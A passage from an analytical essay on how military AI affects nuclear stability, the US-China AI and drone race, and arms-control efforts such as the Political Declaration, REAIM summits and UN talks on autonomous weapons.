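Finding most of the launchers is not enough, however. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive out of 100 |
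|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Under 0.01% | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |

If each launcher's survival were independent of the others', an attack that would probably disarm a country with ten launchers would almost certainly fail to disarm one with a hundred. In practice, their survival would not be independent, because one successful decoy design might save dozens of launchers and one broken code might reveal them all.

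### Why tracking is difficult

Mobile launchers have been hard to find. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's later survey could not confirm that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Aircrews spotted launchers or launches 42 times and located the target well enough to attack in only eight cases. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but China and Russia are much larger than Iraq and have better air defences.

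A launcher can also move after someone finds it. At 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 15 kilometres when a missile arrived half an hour later. If one warhead can destroy a launcher within three kilometres, the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to cover that area. If the missile took ten minutes, the attacker would need at least three. Roads and mountains would reduce the area to cover, and a weapon that received updates in flight might need only one warhead. The attacker therefore needs almost continuous tracking and fast or steerable weapons. AI can speed up the analysis of images, but collecting them still requires a satellite or drone overhead.

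Another problem is that a program can mistake ordinary trucks for launchers. It might recognise 99% of launchers and mistake only 1% of large trucks for them. In a country with 100 launchers and 100,000 large trucks, it would correctly flag 99 launchers and wrongly flag about 1,000 trucks. Attacking every flagged vehicle would take around 1,100 of the roughly 1,700 warheads that the United States has deployed. Other sensors could rule out many of the trucks, but each check takes time, and the launchers keep moving.

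AI can help find submarines by picking a faint sound out of a noisy sea, but only if enough of the sound reaches a sensor. Magnetic detection works only at short range because doubling the distance cuts the strength of a submarine's magnetic field to roughly an eighth. Tracking a whole fleet would require many sensors or drones. Chinese submarines are easier to follow than American ones because they are noisier and have to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Pacific. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, describes how the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, often successfully, so missile submarines can be at risk even without a future breakthrough in detection.

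### Deception and missile defence

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn organised workshops with nuclear and AI experts for RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). The experts disagreed about what AI could do by 2040. Some thought that tracking an entire nuclear force would remain too hard, while others expected enough progress to threaten a country's ability to retaliate. A third group stressed that an enemy could fool the AI. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could undermine stability, but also that it might help leaders avoid mistakes by giving them better intelligence and advice.

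In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist developed the argument about fooling AI much further. He thinks AI will also help countries hide their weapons, and that deception is likely to defeat efforts to track them. A country can learn which features make software recognise a launcher, then put those features on a cheap decoy and conceal them on the real one. It can also create false radio traffic or move empty launchers in patterns that look purposeful. Geist calls systems that do this on a large scale "fog-of-war machines".

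Deception favors the defender because it needs to protect only some of its launchers, while an attacker has to find nearly all of them. If each of 100 launchers has nine convincing decoys, the attacker faces 1,000 targets. But a defender cannot be sure that its decoys work, because a rival that could tell them from real launchers would keep that secret. False movements meant to hide missiles might also look like preparations to fire them.

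In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubt that AI will end mutual vulnerability. They argue that an attacker would need near-perfect confidence that it could find submarines and mobile launchers or intercept the missiles that survive, and that physical limits and countermeasures make such confidence hard to achieve. This seems right for Russia and increasingly for China, but less so for North Korea, whose arsenal is small and whose territory is easier to watch. AI has also progressed quickly since 2025, though faster reasoning does not by itself increase the number of undersea sensors.

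Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike more attractive because it might stop the missiles that survive. If five missiles survived and the defence had an 80% chance of stopping each, it would have a 33% chance of stopping all five. AI may help a defence assign interceptors and tell warheads from decoys, but both follow the same path in space, where there is no air to slow the lighter decoys. An American Physical Society panel found in 2025 that even a small attack by North Korean long-range missiles would be very difficult to defend against reliably. With better software, a defence would still need enough interceptors close enough to reach their targets.

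### Attacks on shared command systems

The radars, satellites and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces are one example of what Acton calls "entanglement" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Missiles can also be entangled, as with China's DF-26, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An attack on a DF-26 brigade or its communications could therefore hit both kinds of force.

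AI could make such attacks more likely while following an ordinary instruction. For example, planners might ask a program which strikes would most disrupt the enemy's conventional missile force. The program maps the communications network and recommends striking the few sites that carry the most traffic. Because those sites are important, they may also carry nuclear orders. If the planners approve the strikes for conventional reasons, officers at enemy headquarters could lose contact with some nuclear units and be unable to tell whether a nuclear attack is coming next.

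Speed makes this worse because if the strikes all took place in one night, the enemy's officers would have to guess at their purpose. A week would give them a chance to see that their silos remained untouched, or to hear an explanation from their rival. Cyber operations are ambiguous even when they do no damage, because an intruder who is only reading messages may also have the access needed to block them.

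The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review warned that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces, their command system or their warning sensors. American planners should therefore expect a rival to consider the same response if it were attacked in this way.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence of Russian restraint. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and American officials told the Washington Post that they were concerned. In June 2025 Ukraine used more than a hundred drones, smuggled into Russia on trucks, to attack bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian officials said that AI helped guide drones that lost their signal. Russia responded with conventional attacks. But Ukraine had not hit Russia's silos or submarines, and Russia had little reason to think that Ukraine, which has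 no nuclear weapons, was preparing a nuclear strike. Russia could interpret an American attack on similar targets very differently.

### The first-strike threshold

A simple model shows how better counterforce could affect a government's choice in a crisis. Let C1 be the cost of striking first, which comes mostly from the enemy's retaliation, and C2 the cost of being struck first. Peace costs nothing. If the government thinks that the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, the expected cost of waiting is:

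*p* × C2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × C2

Striking first costs less than waiting when C1 is smaller than *p* × C2. The government therefore strikes when *p* is greater than C1/C2.

Suppose the damage a government would suffer from being struck first, C2, is 100. If the enemy can retaliate strongly, the damage from striking first, C1, might be 80, and the government would strike only if it thought an attack was more than 80% likely. If AI helps the government find most of the enemy's launchers, C1 might fall to 30 and the threshold to 30%. A government that put the chance of attack at 50% would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though it had no more evidence of an attack.

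The model treats *p* as fixed, although the enemy's decision depends on its own fear of attack, as in Schelling's problem. It includes only two choices, but a government could also disperse its forces, raise their alert level or telephone the other side. It assumes that leaders know the costs. It also leaves out moral objections to killing millions of people. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons.

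The model also assumes that peace involves no loss, which is too optimistic for a state losing a conventional war. Suppose such a state would lose 20 by holding back even without a nuclear attack. Its expected loss from waiting is then 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 80*p*. With C1 at 30, the threshold falls from 30% to 12.5%.

China, the weaker side, may remain reluctant to strike first even as better American tracking makes it more afraid of attack, because the United States could still destroy it in return. China has more to gain from hiding its missiles, building more of them or preparing to launch on warning of an attack. Building more could feed an arms race, and launching on warning would make a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1983 more dangerous.

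China has expanded its arsenal from a few hundred warheads to more than 600, built hundreds of new silos and improved its early warning. Fear of American counterforce and missile defence plausibly explains part of this buildup. Prestige and a wish to deter American intervention over Taiwan may also matter, and any contribution from AI is hard to isolate.

### Why belief matters even if the technology fails

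Geist and Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. If a government thinks its submarines are exposed and puts its missiles on higher alert, the risk of an accidental launch rises whether or not anyone was tracking the submarines.

The Soviet Union's fears in the early 1980s show how this can happen. According to a declassified 1990 US intelligence review, the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model with about 40,000 weighted factors to judge whether the United States was gaining a decisive advantage. Soviet officers abroad also had orders to look for signs of a surprise attack, such as lights on late in government buildings. Some reported such signs without believing that an attack was coming, and their reports reinforced fears in Moscow of an attack that the United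 States was not preparing.

A similar fear of American AI would be hard to correct. The United States could show visitors an empty missile silo, but it could not prove it had no secret tracking program. Revealing how well a program worked would help an adversary defeat it, and a poor test result might look staged. Adversaries would then treat public boasts about AI as evidence, even if the boasts were meant to impress Congress or win a contract.

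The owner of the technology can also be wrong. A president who hears that software has located 98 of an enemy's 100 launchers may think that C1 is low. If 40 of those 98 are decoys, at least 40 real launchers would survive an attack on all 98 targets, and the president would learn this only when the enemy retaliated.

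## Does faster adoption give the United States a lasting advantage?

Hegseth's policy of treating military AI as a race assumes that the country that adopts it fastest will stay ahead. His January memo from the Department of War lists the American strengths he wants to exploit: computing power, AI models, entrepreneurs, capital markets, and data from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate". The United States leads China in most of these, but its AI models are only months ahead, and China can build far more small drones than American factories can.

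### Models

In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model the US government had tested. It trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to CAISI (2026), the government's AI testing centre. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The research group Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

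Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports a different conclusion from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. That figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. People may like two answers equally well even if only one of the models could do a harder task. CAISI measured DeepSeek at 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81% on a well-known public set of programming problems, but at 44% and 78% on a programming test it had kept private. Developers can train on public problems, so the private test is better evidence, and a lag of several months is the better estimate for difficult work.

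The lag is larger in some kinds of hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. All these tests leave out models that companies have not released. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, thinks the true gap may be widening for that reason, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

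The American lead of six to eight months helps the military only if it can deploy new models faster than that. The Pentagon took nearly seven months to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil after announcing that it would, which is about as long as the lead itself. So Hegseth is right that slow adoption can waste the advantage.

### Computing power and data

The American lead in computing power is much larger and should last longer. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million in 2026, while its American rival Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Huawei's output will be under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's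 main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. If it has to rely on Chinese-made memory, that share could stay around 1% through 2028.

American policy could shrink this lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Smuggled chips already made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Time points out that China also has plenty of energy for data centres if it can get the chips.

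Computing power matters most for training large models and running thousands of agents at once, and much less for recognising a tank from a drone, which takes only a small onboard chip. Private companies own most American computing capacity, so the Pentagon can be short of it, as Stanley said it was, even though the United States has more than any other country.

The claim about data is weaker. Much of the American footage comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no air force and little ability to jam signals. The war with Iran added more relevant material. China has less data because its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, describes how the PLA uses computer wargames and predictive models to compensate,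 though simulations are limited by their designers' assumptions about war. Ukraine and Russia have the best data on drone warfare. One Ukrainian system, OCHI, had stored about two million hours of drone video by the end of 2024.

### Drone production

The Pentagon has put about $1.1 billion into its Drone Dominance Program. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, compares the program's target with what Chinese industry could do. The Ukrainian figure in the table comes from Travis Metz, who runs the program, and Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) covers his remarks. The Russian figure is a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes published and the Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026) repeated.

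| Country | Small drones | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 250,000 by the end of 2027 | Planned purchases |
| China | Up to 500,000 a month | Output that industry could quickly reach |
| Ukraine | 6 to 7 million in 2026 | Expected output |
| Russia | 7.3 million in 2026 | Expected output |

Ukraine makes as many drones in about two weeks as the Pentagon plans to buy through the programme by the end of 2027. American deliveries are also late. Kommersant reports that eleven companies won orders in March for 30,000 drones due within five months, but only three had delivered all of theirs by mid-September. Newtalk reports that manufacturers still depend heavily on China for batteries, motors and propellers, and that the Pentagon's ban on Chinese parts forces them to buy more expensive ones elsewhere.

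The United States does not need to match these totals, because the small attack drones that dominate in Ukraine usually fly 10 or 20 kilometres and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. It needs fewer drones with longer range, but it does not yet have many of those. In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to the Middle East in 2026. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that over 24,000 of them were defences against drones and about 1,300 were long-range attack drones.

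The United States' lead over China is clearest in actual use, since it has run a large air campaign with AI-assisted targeting and China has not. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far Chinese forces have adopted AI because they lack reliable access to information.

### "Intelligentised" warfare and its Chinese critics

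Chinese strategists divide modern war into three stages. Mechanised war depends on engines and firepower, and "informatised" war on sensors and networks connecting the forces. In "intelligentised" war, AI interprets the information and helps commanders decide, so the side that understands the battle sooner can paralyse the other by hitting its command posts and networks. The Chinese government wrote in 2019 that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and President Xi Jinping urged the PLA to prepare for it in 2022, according to Euronews (2026). Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, describe intelligentised warfare as central to the PLA's ambition of matching or exceeding American forces by mid-century.

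The theory resembles Hegseth's, partly by design. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that Chinese military writers often cite American operations as examples of effective drone warfare, and that large Chinese drones look much like the American Reaper. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024 for technology used in command, intelligence and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants to buy, some of which may never work. NBR describes AI-enabled command as "distant."

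Sam Bresnick studied Chinese experts' writings for CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that many worry untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on China's own forces. American critics of the Pentagon warn of the same dangers.

The PLA also doubts the competence of some of its officers, a problem that AI could ease or worsen. For about a decade, its own publications have criticized the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. This makes decision-support software attractive to the PLA, but an officer who cannot judge a situation also cannot tell when the software's assessment is wrong. Scholars disagree about how far such weaknesses limit the PLA (Tirk 2026, *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*).

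### Russia in Ukraine

Russia's AI industry is not comparable to America's or China's, but Russia has put AI into weapons by buying parts. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself, using an Nvidia computer module on a Chinese-made circuit board. Onboard target recognition helps because jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

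Russia also found a way around jamming that uses no AI. In 2024 its troops began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. Both sides also keep revising their drones, whose hardware and software need updating every few weeks, according to Newtalk. Russia's experience suggests that troops who can change a weapon quickly may gain more than those who start with the most advanced one.

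### Who gains from a new technology?

Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's autonomy policy, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who gains from a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. If it mainly requires money, rich countries become more powerful, but if it requires deep reorganisation, established powers may lose ground to newcomers with fewer established practices to change. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but its navy kept using them to support battleships. The United States and Japan reorganised their fleets around carriers and overtook it. Because carriers required both money and reorganisation, few other countries copied them, and the American lead has lasted for 80 years.

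AI needs both as well, though copying a program costs far less than copying a carrier. America's weaker point is organisation. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks, while Hegseth's target is 30 days. A program that the Army has cleared for its office network needs separate approval for use in the field. If the Navy wants an engine-monitoring program that the Air Force has already tested, it tests the program again and does not have to read the Air Force's results. Hegseth's campaign against barriers therefore targets the right problem, but a common testing standard would probably save more time than waiving tests one by one.

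In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools across its industries. On this view, being first with a new model matters less than having enough people who can fit AI to everyday work.

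Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, which would favour the United States. The Chinese government is trying to change this. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that China aims to use AI across manufacturing, health care and government rather than reach human-level general AI first. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, contrasts this aim with the American laboratories' bet on superior hardware. The evidence so far is mixed. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. But China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap*.

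Others expect weaker states to gain most, because they can buy cheap drones and download open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers. CAISI notes that users who do this can bypass the developer's safeguards. According to British government testers cited in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, open-weight models now take four to seven months to match the best closed ones, down from six to ten months in early 2025. In a 2024 paper, Chinese military researchers described an intelligence tool they had built from Llama, an open model made by the American company Meta.

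But a military that has access to a weapon may not be able to use it well. Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) and concluded that drones did not cancel out the advantages of a more skilled military with good air defences. They wrote before Ukraine and Russia began making drones by the million, so their argument is stronger on the importance of skill than on the effect of large numbers of drones.

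RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025) breaks the question into smaller contests, including quantity against quality and hiding against finding. The researchers expected AI to make quantity more valuable and to help forces hide through deception. If they are right, some of the benefit of military AI will go to the country with the most factories, China.

These theories fit different parts of the comparison. The American advantage should last longest in work that needs both huge computing power and an experienced organisation, such as offensive cyber operations or campaign planning. It will probably be briefest in small drones and the software that guides them, where rivals can buy the parts and copy the methods.

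### The race as a game

Even a country with no wish to attack may feel that it has to race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, and the other state responds in kind. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their military AI or race. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States and the second the value to China:

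| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

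Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **United States races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still a country's best response if the other races, but it now does better to restrain if the other restrains. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. If the United States believes that China will restrain with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from restraint and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 0.5*q*, from racing. Restraint is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Anything that reduces the harm of restraining while the other country races lowers this threshold. If good intelligence gave a restrained country time to catch up, raising its payoff in that case from 1 to 1.5, the threshold would fall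 to one-half.

Which version fits depends mainly on how much a country gains from racing alone, and for how long. In one case from the nuclear arms race, the gain was brief. The United States began deploying missiles that each carried several warheads for separate targets in 1970. The Soviet Union deployed its own about five years later, and US strategists spent years worrying that these could destroy American missile silos. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the US deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through its implications more carefully.

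AI meant to find nuclear missiles probably resembles that case. A lead might last only until China had more missiles, better decoys or similar software. The value of racing alone could then be nearer to 2.5 than 4. Software for conventional targeting fits the first table better. The United States has already used it against Iran and would be unlikely to give it up just because China did. Some uses, such as filling in travel forms faster, don't belong in either table because they don't make China less safe.

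Restraint on AI for nuclear targeting would still require each government to believe that the other was holding back, which is difficult when neither can easily check. Hegseth's message that all military AI is a race makes it harder for China to believe that the United States is holding back. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense. He feared that talk of a race would lead each side to cut testing, leaving both with less reliable weapons and less to gain from racing.

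### Would a near-monopoly invite sabotage?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American lead might become so large that rivals would try to destroy it. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental tasks. A country that had it alone might be able to disarm everyone else, so its rivals would act before it got there. The rivals could begin by spying and secretly tampering with model training, go on to cyber attacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres if all else failed.

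Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the great powers, because data centres are hard to protect. They also think it can keep the peace by making a bid for dominance pointless. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to make clear what they would respond to and to build data centres far from cities.

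*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The comparison fails in an important way, because a country retaliates after a nuclear attack but would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded, based on a guess about how close it was. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often guess wrong. They can count chips and buildings from outside but may miss a better algorithm, and spying closely enough to detect one could itself provoke a crisis.

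Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. The threat is also believable only if China would take the last step, a missile strike on American data centres. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centre in the world is in Tennessee. Striking it would be an attack on the American homeland and would risk nuclear war, so Beijing would have to fear American superintelligence more than that risk to go ahead.

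China lags by only several months, too little to give the United States the near-monopoly that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind. But the gap in computing power is much wider, and if AI starts to speed up AI research, the country with more computing power could pull away quickly. Sabotage would then be a real danger, but it seems more likely to increase mistrust between the two governments than to keep them in balance.

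### Does American strength keep the peace?

Supporters of rapid adoption reply that American weakness is more dangerous than American strength. They argue that governments start wars when they expect to win with tolerable losses, so a clear American lead should deter China from attacking Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told the Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold up an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. The argument is a good one for weapons of this kind, because drones that sink landing ships threaten an invasion without threatening China's nuclear forces, and so give Beijing little reason to fire first.

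The Pentagon is announcing weapons years before it has them, and they can't deter an attack until they exist. If Chinese leaders wanted to invade Taiwan and believed that the drones would arrive in 2028, the announcement would give them a reason to invade in 2027. There is no public evidence that they reason this way, and many other factors would affect such a decision. Even so, the risk is a reason to prioritise buying drones for Taiwan's defence over programmes that will take longer to have an effect.

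The case also weakens when the lead is in finding Chinese missiles or disabling Chinese command networks. Such a lead may deter a cautious government in peacetime but tempt it to fire early in a crisis. In his memo, Hegseth asks for speed in all of these at once. An American president could get most of the deterrent benefit by speeding up work on the weapons that stop an invasion and taking more time over those that put China's nuclear forces at risk.

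## What agreements could limit the risks?

Arms control usually depends on counting weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and let inspectors visit the other's bases to check. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. No treaty of this kind has ever covered military AI. Existing measures are mostly promises that outsiders cannot check, though some proposed measures would need much less checking than others.

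### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

Limits on military AI would be harder to verify than limits on missile silos, because satellites can photograph silos but not software. If two drone boats had the same hull, gun and sensors, but only one needed an operator's approval to fire, an inspector could tell them apart only by examining their software. Few navies would allow this, because a rival could learn from the code how to fool the boat. A navy that did allow it could still load a different version minutes after the inspector left.

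Civilian uses of AI make military uses harder to limit. Software that recognises lorries for a delivery company needs little more than new training images to recognise missile launchers, so no government can ban the underlying technology. Data centres are easier to see than software, and counting their chips might help limit the largest models, but it would not limit drones, which need little computing power.

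Whether a government gains by cheating on an agreement depends partly on the chance of getting caught. Suppose it values cheating at 10 and the harm from exposure, through retaliation and lost trust, at 30. On average it gains by cheating if the chance of exposure is below one in three. A secret change to a targeting program might well fall below that threshold, but using a drone boat to ram another country's ship in front of its cameras would not. Agreements about machines' observable behavior are therefore more promising than agreements about their code.

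### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing countries pledge to review new weapons for legality, train staff to recognise automation bias, test systems for well-defined uses and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. They also pledge to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

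The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. For the United States, it mostly repeats principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The February draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the final version left this out.

The declaration's standing in Washington is now uncertain. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from it, but *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Pentagon still has its own rules on testing and human judgement, but the declaration does little to stop it from relaxing them.

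### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each has ended with a voluntary document, and the great powers have drifted away, as figures from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) show:

| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
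| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña initially signed the declaration on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Spanish government's list of signatories, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45. It includes Ukraine and three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan), but not Russia.

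The joint declaration on military AI that the United States refused to sign is not binding. Its signatories "invite" governments and companies to test their systems thoroughly, keep records and make sure that decision-support software does not replace human judgement. So reluctance to accept binding rules, the reason a Beijing Daily reporter gives in an article summarised by Geopolitechs, cannot fully explain the refusal. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

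The Seoul document called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions. An expert commission set up through the summits later recommended making such control legally binding, but the A Coruña document omits the recommendation. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

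President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published this in its own account of the meeting. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and the statement covers only the decision, not the warning systems that inform it. But it was the first time the two leaders had made this commitment together, and a later leader who automated the decision would be breaking a public commitment.

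In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials of the Biden administration had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. They agreed to hold further talks by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

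China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). One of them is a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which leaves the scope unclear. The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single truck as a target, but the second might not. "Involved" could also mean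 anything from examining each target to approving a list of a thousand.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) describes the leaders as far apart in Shenzhen, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Until the two governments publish a text, the understanding is best treated as a sign that both are willing to talk about military AI.

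### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Most of the members agreed with him, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

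The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty weakened their text to win over both countries. They first proposed to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on the last morning, they were offering to "negotiate" an "instrument" that might not be binding but would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

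Governments have until 2028 to work out an instrument whose legal status is undecided. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she conceded that it could be viewed less favorably. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his account describes Russia's role in the final hours more clearly than that of the United States. Both countries still have a veto over the next steps.

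Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty without the objectors, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would constrain its members and might stigmatize the weapons, but it would not bind the forces most likely to confront each other in the Taiwan Strait.

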